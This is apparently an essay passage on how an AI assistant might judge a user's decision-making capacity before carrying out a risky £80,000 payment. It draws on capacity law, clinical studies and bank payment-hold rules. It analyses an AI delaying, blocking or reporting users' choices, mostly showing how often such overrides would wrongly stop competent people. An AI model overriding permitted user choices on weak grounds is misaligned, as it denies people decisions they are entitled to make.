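A capacity test can pass someone who can't decide or fail someone who can. Douglas argues that wrongly passing a patient usually does more harm when she refuses treatment than when she accepts it. Doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for their patients, so a patient who accepts without capacity will probably get what she needs anyway. This justifies a more demanding test for refusals, even if the level of capacity actually required is the same for both choices.

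His argument can be put as a simple formula. The formula and the figures here are only an illustration, and the units are arbitrary. Let *p* be the probability that the choice is competent, *A* the wrong of overriding a competent choice, and *H* the harm of letting an incompetent one stand. Overriding has an expected cost of *pA*, because it does wrong only if the person was competent. Letting the choice stand has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. The AI should override when *pA* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as saying:

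*p* < *H* / (*A* + *H*)

Suppose the AI thinks it 80% likely that the woman is competent, so that *p* = 0.8.

| *A* | *H* | Threshold | Expected cost of overriding | Expected cost of letting the choice stand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | The choice stands |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 8 | 18 | The AI overrides |
| 90 | 90 | 0.5 | 72 | 18 | The choice stands |

When *H* rises from 10 to 90 and *A* stays at 10, the AI stops a woman who is four times as likely to be competent as not, even though the evidence about her mind hasn't changed. This in effect reverses the presumption of capacity for riskier decisions, since she now has to show that she can decide.

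When *A* rises to 90 as well, the threshold falls back to 0.5. Pugh criticises Douglas for overlooking this possibility. Wrongly overriding someone is also worse when the stakes are high, because large decisions do more to determine whether a person's life follows their own values. Stopping a competent woman from making the biggest investment of her life wrongs her more than stopping an £80 payment. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *A* to *H*, so it stays the same if both grow in proportion. If *A* is always larger than *H*, as someone who puts autonomy first might hold, the threshold stays below 0.5 however much money is involved.

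Unlike a welfare floor, the formula always lets a certainly competent choice stand, because the threshold is below 1 as long as *A* is above zero. But an assessor is never quite certain. With *A* at 10 and *H* at 990, the threshold is 0.99, so the AI would stop the clear-headed woman in version A if it were only 95% sure she was competent. If a designer lets *H* grow while *A* stays fixed, the formula becomes very close to a welfare floor for large losses, and an AI with many users will wrongly stop many competent choices.

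*H* is also hard to estimate. The sum of money isn't enough, because losing £80,000 might be a disappointment to a woman of 58 with a good pension and a disaster to one without. The AI would have to judge how badly off the loss would leave her, and weigh that against the chance that the venture succeeds and what success would be worth to her. The legal scholar Elyn Saks raised the same difficulty about the sliding scale in 1991, asking "who is to define harm?" She later accepted a stricter standard for extremely consequential decisions, but still objected that a variable standard makes the assessor the judge of whether a decision is good.

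*H* is the harm the woman would suffer if her judgement were unreliable, so her own answer tonight can't settle how large it is. What she said about money and security when she was well is a better guide, but somebody still has to turn that into a number and compare it with the wrong of overriding her. A designer who chose the soft-paternalist trigger to avoid estimating people's welfare would therefore have to estimate it anyway to decide how sure the AI must be. Welfare may also enter the test in other ways.

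*Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023) defends an ability threshold that rises with the risk of the decision against charges of paternalism and incoherence. Kim and Berens place abilities on a scale from 0, for someone in a coma, to 100. People near either end are obvious cases, and those in between fall in a zone of uncertainty. A fixed threshold, which ignores risk, has to sit in the middle of that zone. A variable one sits lower for low-risk decisions, where it wrongly excludes fewer competent people, and higher for high-risk decisions, where it wrongly excludes more. Because low-risk decisions are much more common, Kim and Berens conclude that a fixed threshold wrongly excludes competent people more often overall.

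That is a good reason to be lenient about small decisions but a weaker reason to be strict about large ones, because counting errors gives wrongly blocking a lunch order the same weight as wrongly blocking a decision about someone's life savings. Assessors also rarely test anyone's capacity to make a trivial decision, so many of the errors that Kim and Berens attribute to a fixed threshold would never happen, though they could if an AI tested every instruction.

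### Getting better evidence instead

Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Pugh would keep it where it is and require better evidence when more is at stake, which he hopes would reduce both. He adapts an example from the official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act, in which an elderly man called Elliot breaks his leg and tells hospital staff that he won't return to his care home. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. An old-age psychiatrist might find that he isn't depressed, which would protect him from a mistaken finding of incapacity. His daughter might report that he has always said the opposite about the home, which would be a reason to talk to him again before accepting his decision.

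The figures in the table support Pugh. Suppose, unrealistically, that one more conversation would reveal for certain whether the woman is competent. Without it, the AI's better option has an expected loss of 2 when *A* and *H* are both 10, and of 18 when both are 90. The threshold is 0.5 in both cases, but the AI has nine times as much reason to hold the conversation when the stakes are higher. Riskier choices can therefore justify more investigation even if they don't justify changing the standard.

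Investigating a choice has drawbacks. Pugh mentions the time and effort it takes, the distress of having one's mind examined, and the risk that a person will come to trust herself less. It can also take so long that the opportunity passes. If the venture closes to investors at midnight, an AI that postpones the discussion until tomorrow has made the decision for her.

### How the Mental Capacity Act takes account of risk

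The Act contains no sliding scale, although earlier cases used one, and Shipsides and colleagues trace the change. The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, doubted that graver decisions needed "greater capacity" and thought an understanding in broad terms was enough for any decision. But it assumed that courts would want stronger proof when the consequences were grave. In a 2008 child-protection case in the House of Lords, Lady Hale rejected any such variation and insisted on "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less". The Court of Protection has since followed that ruling in capacity cases. In the formula, English courts fix the threshold at 0.5, as if *A* and *H* were always equal.

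Risk still matters, because it affects what a person has to understand. Shipsides and colleagues compare two men with the same head injuries who each want to make a speculative investment. The first would stake a tiny fraction of his savings, so he has little to consider beyond having slightly less money. The second would stake nearly everything, and the reasonably foreseeable consequences include being unable to pay for the care he will need. He must therefore be able to understand what that care is, what it costs and how a loss would affect it. An assessor might find that only the first man has capacity, though their abilities are identical and the legal standard is the same.

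This also avoids the odd result about Joe. He has to understand the same relevant information whether he accepts or refuses the operation, because it covers the consequences of both choices.

The approach works only when a riskier choice is also more complicated. In his earlier book, Pugh points out that a patient who is bleeding heavily can easily understand what refusing a transfusion means, while a strategic board game involves no risk but can be very hard to think through. The venture in version C may be more like the transfusion, because the main risk is easy to state and any difficulty the woman has is in weighing it.

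For Shipsides and colleagues, risk also affects how much effort an assessor must make. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a patient with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors took the refusals at face value. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life because the doctors should have settled whether he had capacity before relying on his answer. This requirement resembles Pugh's proposal, but it is a legal duty.

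Most assessments never reach a court, and the Act is looser about these. It protects carers from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish whether a person has capacity, and reasonably believe that she lacks it and that they are acting in her best interests. Shipsides and colleagues accept that in an emergency, when acting would save her life, carers can have a fairly weak basis for believing that she lacks capacity. This seems to amount to requiring less evidence of incapacity because the stakes are high, which is the kind of sliding scale that they say the courts have ruled out.

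A lost investment is rarely an emergency of that sort. An AI that followed the courts' approach could send the woman's £80 at once. Before sending £80,000, it would go through the capacity test with her, and talk to her again in the morning if the offer would still be open. If it still thought she was 80% likely to have capacity, it would send the money. An AI that set *A* at 10 and *H* at 90 would refuse on the same evidence.

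## Judging capacity accurately, by people and by machines

An AI that estimates an 80% chance that a woman has capacity needs some basis for that figure. Doctors have judged capacity for decades, and researchers have measured how many patients lack it, how often doctors recognize this, and how closely assessors agree.

### How often patients lack capacity

The best-known early study is *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* by Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), two designers of the four-part test of capacity. They tested 249 patients in hospital with schizophrenia, major depression or angina, and 249 healthy people, each matched to a patient on age, sex, race, education and occupation. They set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of any healthy group would count as impaired. The table gives the percentage of each group that fell below the cut-offs.

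| Group | Understanding | Reasoning | Appreciation | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75) | 28.0 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 52 |
| Depression (92) | 5.4 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 24 |
| Angina (82) | 7.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Healthy (249) | 2.4 | 2.0 | Not tested | 4 |

Most of the psychiatric patients took the tests within a few days of admission. The study probably still underestimates the rates of impairment, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of it. But Grisso and Appelbaum warn that a low score is not a finding of incapacity, and that a court might find that many low scorers have capacity.

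The choice of test also affects which patients fail. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions* analysed groups with the same diagnoses and sizes, and found that each test classed a similar share of people as impaired but identified different people. More people failed when they had to pass two or three tests. An AI that required appreciation as well as understanding would therefore override the choices of some people who had understood everything.

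Later reviews cover many more patients. Sessums and Zembrzuska (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, combined 43 studies and estimated that 2.8% of healthy elderly people and 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, estimated 34% in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 2020 review of reviews, *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, reports a lower psychiatric figure, with a median of 29% lacking capacity for treatment decisions.

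Hospital records show higher rates of incapacity because staff mostly assess patients whose capacity they already doubt. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, 69% of the assessments of patients with bipolar disorder found incapacity, but only about 12% of admissions for that disorder had an assessment on file. An AI trained on such records could greatly overestimate how many people with the disorder lack capacity.

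Much of the remaining disagreement comes from researchers using different cut-offs. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 newer studies. Among those that didn't specify which treatment patients were deciding about, rates of incapacity ranged from 10% to 87%. In one Irish sample of 215 inpatients, 1.86% lacked capacity when researchers counonly the very lowest scores on the MacCAT-T interview, and 34.9% did when they applied Irish legal criteria. A company could likewise truthfully report a low or a much higher rate of incapacity among its users, depending on the criterion it chose.

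### What clinicians miss and where they disagree

According to Sessums and Zembrzuska, clinicians recognised only 42% of patients who lacked capacity. They were more reliable when they did judge a patient incapable, since they were 7.9 times as likely to make this judgment about patients without capacity as about patients with it. These figures imply that clinicians wrongly judged about 5% of capable patients to be incapable.

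Doctors miss so many impaired patients partly because they mostly question capacity when a patient refuses treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a study in which about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refused. At least 23% of their own patients with schizophrenia had a serious impairment, which means many impaired patients must have been agreeing to treatment without anyone asking how they had decided. An AI that tests capacity only before risky payments would similarly miss people who leave their money where it is because they can't think about moving it.

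Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In a review of 20 studies, Marcó-García and colleagues found ten that reported agreement, mostly using the MacCAT-T, and several had kappas of 0.95 or more. However, in most of these studies the raters had assessed the same interview together, and only three of the 20 used assessors who were blind to other information about the patient.

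Psychiatrists who had to give a plain yes or no agreed much less. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites work by Scott Kim, the psychiatrist who ran the 2006 experiment on risk, in which five experienced psychiatrists watched 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. They judged whether each person could consent to a research trial or appoint somebody to decide for them. Kappas were between 0.40 and 0.45 for the group and between 0.17 and 0.64 for individual pairs. The psychiatrists differed in how strict they were, and were only moderately consistent with their own earlier judgements. Their own values may also have influenced their judgements.

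*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024) also found that judgments of capacity varied greatly when five specialists interviewed 34 outpatients with schizophrenia without a standard set of questions. Each specialist discussed an imaginary treatment from their own field, so some of the variation may reflect differences between the conversations. Results from two structured scales given to the same patients agreed well.

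A fixed set of questions and scoring rules seems to help people agree on scores. It helps less with deciding how low a score must be for someone to count as lacking capacity. Marcó-García and colleagues note that assessors disagree most about patients whose capacity is borderline or fluctuating. An AI would need the most help with these patients.

### When nearly all choices are sound

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Suppose an AI screens 100,000 choices, 1,000 (1%) of which are defective. If it catches 90% of the defective choices and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it will flag 900 defective choices and 4,950 sound ones, so only about 15% of its flags will be right. The table shows what happens as the AI makes fewer false alarms while still catching 90% of the defective choices.

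| Sound choices wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

The AI misses 100 defective choices in every row. Reducing wrong flags would raise the share of flags that are correct far more than catching these missed cases would. At a 5% error rate, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift that share only from 15% to 17%.

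The general rule is that the odds of a defect after a flag equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two flagging rates:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of defective choices flagged ÷ share of sound choices flagged)

In the first row, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 99. The clinicians whom Sessums and Zembrzuska reviewed had a ratio of 7.9. On a ward where 26% of patients lack capacity, about 74% of their findings of incapacity would be correct. If they were equally good at judging a population in which 1% lack capacity, about 7% of those findings would be correct.

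*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) examined 195 patients newly admitted to a medical ward in a Swiss hospital. Thirty-eight were unconscious or plainly too impaired to consent, and a senior psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity. The accuracy figures imply that experienced clinicians identified 8 of those 14 and wrongly flagged 5 capable patients. A questionnaire identified 5 and wrongly flagged 12. It correctly cleared almost 92% of the capable patients, but about 70% of the patients it flagged had capacity.

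An AI service could repeat such errors on a large scale. Suppose ten million users each make one large financial decision a year, and the rates in the first row apply. The AI would catch 90,000 defective decisions, miss 10,000, and wrongly flag 495,000 sound ones. If every flag led to an override, the service would block 495,000 people from carrying out sound decisions, most of whom would never have given a doctor or a judge reason to test their capacity.

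The threshold formula from the sliding scale doesn't necessarily prevent this. After a flag in the first row, the choice still has about an 85% chance of being sound. If the designer treats wrongly letting a choice stand as nine times worse than wrongly overriding it, the threshold is 90%, and the AI should override every flagged choice even though about five in six of those overrides would be wrong. A designer who finds that unacceptable has probably given too little weight to the wrong of overriding a competent person.

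The 1% rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how many users' decisions are defective. The rate is presumably higher among people sending their life savings to a stranger at midnight than among people paying rent, so an AI would make better use of a capacity test if it tested only the riskier choices. It could also test flagged choices again. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 810 of the original 900 defective choices and about 250 of the 4,950 sound ones would fail both, so 77% of the choices flagged twice would be defective. But the AI would miss 190 defective choices, compared with 100 using one test.

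A second assessment of a user's capacity would be a useful check only if its mistakes were independent of the first's, and a second model reading the same messages could easily repeat the first model's mistakes. Someone who has spoken to the user is more likely to notice what the messages don't show.

### Language models as assessors

Turkish courts ask boards of three medical specialists whether an adult needs a guardian. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) compared language models with one such board in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*. They gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet anonymised summaries of 234 court cases, together with the relevant law. The models had to choose between full guardianship, three less common or less restrictive measures, and no guardianship.

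Gemini matched the board most often, in 86.3% of cases. The board had recommended full guardianship in 65.8% of cases, so a program that always gave that answer would have matched it about two-thirds of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the three models, which is higher than it was among Kim's psychiatrists, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. When Aydogan and colleagues repeated the test about a month later, the models gave the same answer 94 to 97% of the time.

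The models did much worse on a form of guardianship for old age or serious illness that people must request for themselves. They matched the board in only about 30% of these cases, usually recommending full guardianship instead. The summaries didn't record whether the person had asked for help, so the models lacked a legally essential fact. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to people's remaining abilities. If so, the models were partly following the status approach, which modern capacity law is meant to replace.

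Between 92% and 95% of the models' recommendations for full guardianship matched the board's, but that share depends on how common guardianship was in the sample. The highest detection rate of any model was 94%, and the lowest rate of wrong recommendations among the other cases was 10%. If an AI with both rates screened 100,000 people, of whom 1% needed a guardian, it would recommend guardianship correctly for 940 people and wrongly for 9,900, so about 9% of its recommendations would be right.

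The models also had a great deal of help from specialists, who had already examined each person. The sample case includes their findings that a woman had trouble following the interview and showed impaired insight and judgement. The 44 invented cases in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, another comparison of language models with doctors, provide similar information. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital, and the text states that he is distressed but knows who and where he is. An AI handling someone's money would have to find out such things for itself. All three models in the Turkish study already have stronger successors, which may well read case files better but would not necessarily be good at interviewing people.

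Research on depression suggests that models may disagree about individuals even when they work from interviews. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters, then had them rate 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Some models rated everyone as more depressed, and adjusting the scores removed much of that effect. But raters limited to flagging equal numbers of people still disagreed about roughly one person in five.

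Depression isn't the same as incapacity, and a structured capacity interview might produce better agreement. Still, the result should concern any company that plans to update its AI. A customer could fail a capacity check in March and pass it in April because the company had switched models, even if each model always gave her the same answer.

Having a person make the final decision may not remove the problem. In a smaller part of the Turkish study, two specialists reviewed 60 cases with and without a model's recommendation. They revised their first judgement in 13.3% of cases without the recommendation and in 6.7% with it. The AI may have helped them get it right sooner or made them less inclined to think again.

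### Age as a stand-in for maturity

Chatbot companies have started to estimate users' ages from how they use the service and to restrict the accounts of people who seem to be under 18. Age estimation is easier than a capacity interview and has a correct answer, so a company can compare its guesses with dates of birth to work out how many adults it wrongly treats as children.

Age is only a rough guide to whether someone can make a decision. A rule based on age is a status test, and an AI applying it can make two kinds of error. It may mistake a 19-year-old for a minor, or it may correctly identify a user as 16 but wrongly infer that she can't understand the decision. A perfect age estimate would prevent only the first kind.

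*Assessing children's competence to consent in research* tries to measure competence directly, using a capacity interview with children aged 6 to 18. The same interview has to work for children with very different vocabularies, and a pilot study found some minor problems with six-year-olds. A company may reasonably prefer to use age for decisions where the law already sets a minimum. For adults, age is almost no guide to whether a choice is defective. The woman in the savings case, for example, is 58 in all four versions.

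### A proposed gate for assisted suicide

Philip Nitschke, a physician who campaigns for access to assisted dying, wants an AI to replace psychiatrists in deciding who has the capacity to choose it. Farrant describes the proposed test in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*. An avatar would interview the person and judge their capacity. A pass would last 24 hours, after which the person would have to retake the test. In January 2026, early versions of the software existed, but no one had reported an independent validation. Nitschke hoped to run it alongside psychiatric reviews for the time being.

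Nitschke argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own preconceptions. Kim's results support the complaint about inconsistency but don't show that software would be more accurate, since a program can consistently make the same mistake about everybody. Critics worry that an AI could mistake a person's distress for informed consent. Hannah van Kolfschooten of the Law Centre for Health and Life at the University of Amsterdam argues that AI should support end-of-life decisions and not make them.

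The 24-hour limit makes sense because capacity changes. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a group of 160 psychiatric patients in which the share without capacity fell from 24.3% at admission to 5.4% at follow-up. But people can also lose capacity within a day, and an expiry time doesn't prevent repeated attempts, so any test of this kind also needs a rule for what happens after someone fails. If a test wrongly passes 10% of people who lack capacity, and each attempt is independent, 27% of them will have passed at least once after three attempts and 65% after ten.

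A gate also reverses soft paternalism's usual presumption of capacity. It blocks everyone until they have shown that they have capacity, instead of letting a choice go ahead unless the AI finds a defect. That might be defensible for an irreversible act, but in this case wrongly passing someone who lacks capacity could lead to their death. Nobody could responsibly accept that risk without knowing how often such errors occur.

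### Validation without an agreed answer

Calculating how often people are wrongly judged to have capacity requires knowing who really had it. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research* acknowledges that there is no gold standard and instead uses the judgement of doctors who were given instructions meant to make their judgements more consistent.

Researchers can set a cut-off from their own theory of what a decision requires, from healthy people's scores, or from experts' judgements, and the results can be very different. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, 84% of the 37 patients failed on at least one ability when the standard came from healthy people's scores, and 62% failed when experts set it. Eight patients therefore passed or failed depending on the method, and measuring their abilities better wouldn't settle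 which method was right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several reasons to doubt a finding of capacity. The assessor may have used the test badly, the test may be a poor measure of the abilities it targets, or it may target the wrong abilities. If an AI agreed perfectly with a panel of experts, that would reduce some doubts about how it used the test, but the AI would share any mistake the panel had made about which abilities matter.

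A company can't tell whether its test judges capacity accurately by counting how many of the people it stopped would have lost their money. The woman in version A may lose everything after a sound decision, and the woman in version C may make a fortune while manic. Tuning the test to predict losses would turn it into an outcome test.

Other evidence is more useful, though none of it is conclusive. Sometimes an independent source reveals a defect in a choice, as when the police confirm that a company was a fraud. Researchers could also test the same people during an episode of illness and after recovery, to see whether the AI detects the change. People who have recovered could say whether they regard the earlier choice as their own, although a woman whose blocked investment later tripled in value might remember her state of mind as sounder than it was.

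Independent assessors could check an AI's judgments by assessing the same conversations without knowing its answer. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial protocol on advance decisions in dementia, describes a similar check on human assessors. Dementia care managers will assess whether patients can consent to making an advance directive, and a physician or psychotherapist will then assess the recorded conversations. A company using this kind of check would have to include a random sample of the choices its AI had let through, because reviewing only the flagged choices would not show how many defective ones the AI had missed.

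The company would also need separate error rates for different groups of users. Marcó-García and colleagues found two studies in which assessors were less likely to judge that Black patients had capacity than that white patients did. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm, but Marcó-García and colleagues call for more research on whether biased raters contributed. An AI trained on such assessments could reproduce any bias in them. Aydogan and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy by age or sex, though their sample was too small to rule out modest differences.

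### Learning to pass

An assessor should want to see some improvement with practice. Grisso and Appelbaum first read patients a full description of a disorder and its treatments, then went through it again one paragraph at a time. Average understanding rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10 among patients with schizophrenia, and from 6.6 to 8.0 among those with depression. These patients had learned about the treatment, and an assessor who stopped after the first reading would have underestimated some of them.

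People can also prepare for the test. If an AI asks every customer what they would live on after losing their savings, good answers will soon be on the internet, and another chatbot could write a personal one in seconds. A customer who wants her money moved tonight has far more reason to prepare than a patient in a hospital study. The AI's scores could stay consistent while measuring less and less of what customers understand, so a company can't rely on a validation it carried out before launch.

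An AI could make it harder to pass with rehearsed answers by asking about the person's own life, following up on her answers and asking her for a consequence that nobody has mentioned. But this would make the test depend more on verbal skill. Grisso and Appelbaum found that patients of lower socioeconomic status tended to score worse on understanding when they had to explain the information in their own words. A harder test might catch some coached answers but also wrongly stop more people with little schooling.

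In version B of the savings case, the fraudster could coach the woman by telling her that her AI always fusses about new ventures and giving her a sensible answer to repeat about her salary and working until seventy. She could then score well on reasoning and seem to appreciate the risk, while still believing in a company that doesn't exist. The AI would learn more from looking up the company in the official register than from asking her another question.

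## Choosing what the AI may do when a choice fails

Suppose the AI looks up the company in version B and finds that it doesn't exist. The woman's choice is uninformed, so the trigger permits an override but doesn't require one. It also leaves open whether the AI should cancel the payment, hold it overnight or just tell her what it has found.

### From a warning to a block

The table lists the AI's options, roughly from least to most intrusive, and what the woman loses under each if her choice was sound after all.

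| Response | What the AI does | Cost if her choice was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her the missing fact, then sends the money | A minute's reading |
| Ask | Puts a question to her and waits for the answer | A few minutes and some irritation |
| Delay | Holds the payment until a stated time | The investment, if the offer closes first |
| Decline to help | Leaves her to pay through her bank | Some effort, or the investment if the AI is her only way to pay |
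| Call in another person | Tells her sister or her bank | Her privacy, which nobody can restore |
| Block or reverse | Stops the payment by any route, or gets the money back | The investment |

The AI can inform her or ask her questions without overriding her choice. A delay overrides her choice for as long as it lasts, and declining to help does too if she has no other practical way to pay.

The order is only approximate. Most people would rather wait an hour than have an AI call their sister about a possible manic episode. Hidden influence is also hard to place in it. *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (Kühler, 2021) gives examples that range from an app that leaves certain foods out of its suggestions to a car that won't start for a drunk driver. The driver knows what has happened and can call a taxi, but the app's user may never learn there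 were other options. An AI that quietly stopped showing the woman risky investments could interfere with her more than one that openly held a payment.

Kühler also doubts that installing an app amounts to agreeing to everything it does. If you let a friend influence your everyday decisions, you can still object when he hides an option because he thinks it would be bad for you. A designer therefore can't treat acceptance of the terms of service as consent to delays and phone calls. Specific consent given in advance would make both much easier to justify.

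Even the mildest responses need testing. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests, and other models scored the replies on six kinds of support for users' agency. One kind of test checked whether a model would correct a single false statement in a dense paragraph when the user had asked for nothing. In another, the request lacked crucial information, and a model lost four points out of ten if its question missed the most important gap. Support for agency was low to moderate overall and did not consistently improve as models became more capable. A designer therefore can't assume that a newer model will ask the woman the right question before it tries a stronger response.

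### Stopping someone to find out

Feinberg lets the official at the unsafe bridge hold the man only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If the man knows and still wants to cross, the official must let him go, even if the official is sure that the bridge will collapse.

For an AI, this means that a temporary hold is justified only if the extra time could answer a question. Waiting until morning makes sense if the AI wants to see whether the woman has slept, or to reach her when her partner isn't in the room. If the AI already knows that she is informed, free and well, it shouldn't delay the payment in the hope that she will change her mind. The hold also needs an end, because an AI that renewed it every evening "to be certain" would in effect be blocking the payment.

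In his 1971 paper, Feinberg argued that the state might reasonably presume that people who want to sell themselves into slavery never choose it voluntarily, because testing each case would be so costly and uncertain. An AI can ask questions at almost no cost, so it has less need of blanket presumptions. But sometimes it will have asked everything it usefully can and still be unsure. If the doubt is about capacity, the English presumption means the woman is treated as having it. A designer could extend that presumption to threats and deception, so that the AI would stop acting on an unresolved suspicion when the hold ended.

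### What a delay costs

Delay is a tempting compromise because someone who has to wait can still do what they like afterwards. Some governments impose waiting periods on gun purchases, sterilisation and divorce. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2026) tested whether people become less inclined to restrict someone's choices when they can make that person wait.

In November 2023, 2,702 Americans made a rule for a stranger who would play a game with 25 boxes. The player earns $20 for every box opened but loses everything if one of them hides a "curveball". Opening *n* boxes earns an average of 20*n*(1 − *n*/25) dollars, which peaks at about $125 for 12 or 13 boxes. Every respondent could cap how many boxes the player was allowed to open.

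Grossmann divided the respondents into four groups. In the first, the player had to decide immediately. In the second, the player decided a day after learning the rules, and in the third, the player decided immediately but could revise the decision a day later. Respondents in the fourth group chose whether the player would decide immediately or wait a day.

On average, respondents thought the player should open 9.6 boxes, predicted that the average player would open 11.4, and set the cap at 17.5. Most allowed more risk than they approved of, and about a third set no cap at all. They expected players with a day to think to open about one box fewer than players who had to decide at once. Yet the average cap was 17.7 boxes for players who waited and 17.4 for those who didn't, and the data rule out even a modest effect of waiting.

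In the group that could impose a wait, 38.7% did so, and their caps were no looser than those of the others. They added the wait to the cap instead of replacing it, so 78.0% of this group restricted the player in some way, compared with 67.9% of those who could only set a cap. Grossmann suggests that people see waiting as a remedy for moderate mistakes and caps as a remedy for extreme ones, though the experiment could not confirm this.

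A company that lets its AI delay payments should therefore not assume that it will block fewer of them. But the respondents had no reason to use fewer restrictions. They lost nothing by adding a second one, and the wait didn't delay the player because the survey took two days anyway. A calm calculation about boxes may also be a poor guide to decisions people make in distress. And since the experiment studied the people making the rules, with only four actual players, it can't show whether thinking overnight improves anyone's choice.

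Grossmann also points out that a waiting period burdens people who have already thought carefully as much as those who haven't. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into Feinberg's idea of soft paternalism. If the woman in version A has spent six months studying the venture, waiting another night doesn't help her. At the error rates in the first screening example, an AI that delayed every flagged choice would delay more than five sound choices for each defective one.

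A law has to make everyone wait the same number of days, but an AI can ask the woman when she first thought of investing and what she has done since. If her messages show months of research, it could count that time towards the wait. It could also hold only the part of the payment she can't afford to lose, or send the money in a way that lets her cancel the payment.

### How banks hold suspicious payments

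Britain has a delay rule for almost exactly this situation. A bank must normally get a customer's payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let banks delay a payment within the UK beyond that deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer.

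The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It may then hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and not beyond the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. If it receives the order on a Friday, it could hold the money until the following Thursday if there are no public holidays. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything she needs to do to help it decide, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes her.

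This is close to Feinberg's temporary intervention, since the bank needs a specific suspicion, must use the time to investigate, and faces a deadline. The rule would cover version B but not versions A and C, where the venture is honest. It fits version D badly because a partner's threat may involve no fraud or dishonesty.

Banks also have a financial reason to be careful. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000. The woman's bank may have to repay most or all of the £80,000 if it goes to a fraudster, but would owe her little for wrongly delaying an honest investment. An AI company with the same incentives would probably hold too many payments.

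American brokers can wait much longer. Rule 2165 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. If a firm reasonably believes that somebody is financially exploiting such a customer, it may hold a transaction or withdrawal for 15 business days. It may add 10 more if its internal review supports the suspicion. A 2022 amendment allows another 30 if the firm has also reported the matter to a state authority. The maximum is 55 business days, or about eleven weeks, and most investment offers would have closed by then.

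The American rule protects a 66-year-old because of her age but doesn't cover a healthy 58-year-old facing the same fraudster. The British design seems better for an AI. It depends on what has gone wrong with the payment, and four business days is usually enough to look up a company or speak to a customer twice.

### Who decides after a finding of incapacity

A delay can't resolve every case. If the woman in version C still can't weigh the risk after several days, somebody else has to decide for her, and the AI doesn't gain that authority just by finding that she can't. In England and Wales, she could have appointed an attorney in advance to manage her money. If she didn't, the Court of Protection can decide or appoint a deputy. Her sister has no automatic authority over her bank account.

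Under the Mental Capacity Act, whoever decides for the woman must act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. In *Aintree v James* (2013), Lady Hale explained that the purpose of this test is to look at the matter from the patient's point of view. But the decision-maker still has to decide what would be best for the woman.

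Welfare therefore becomes relevant again once the woman fails the capacity test. To decide whether sending £80,000 is in her best interests, her attorney must estimate how losing the money would affect her life, much as the designer of a welfare floor must. If the AI itself applied a best-interests standard by refusing any payment that left her with less than six months' rent, it would be using a welfare floor, though only for people without capacity.

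Many American states prefer substituted judgment where there is evidence of what the patient would have wanted. Under this standard, the decision-maker instead tries to choose what the person would have chosen if she had capacity. For the cautious saver, that probably means keeping the money. For the woman who has always been impulsive, it might mean sending it, even while she is manic. That result respects her character and leaves her unprotected, which is uncomfortable but consistent with the reasons for adopting the trigger.

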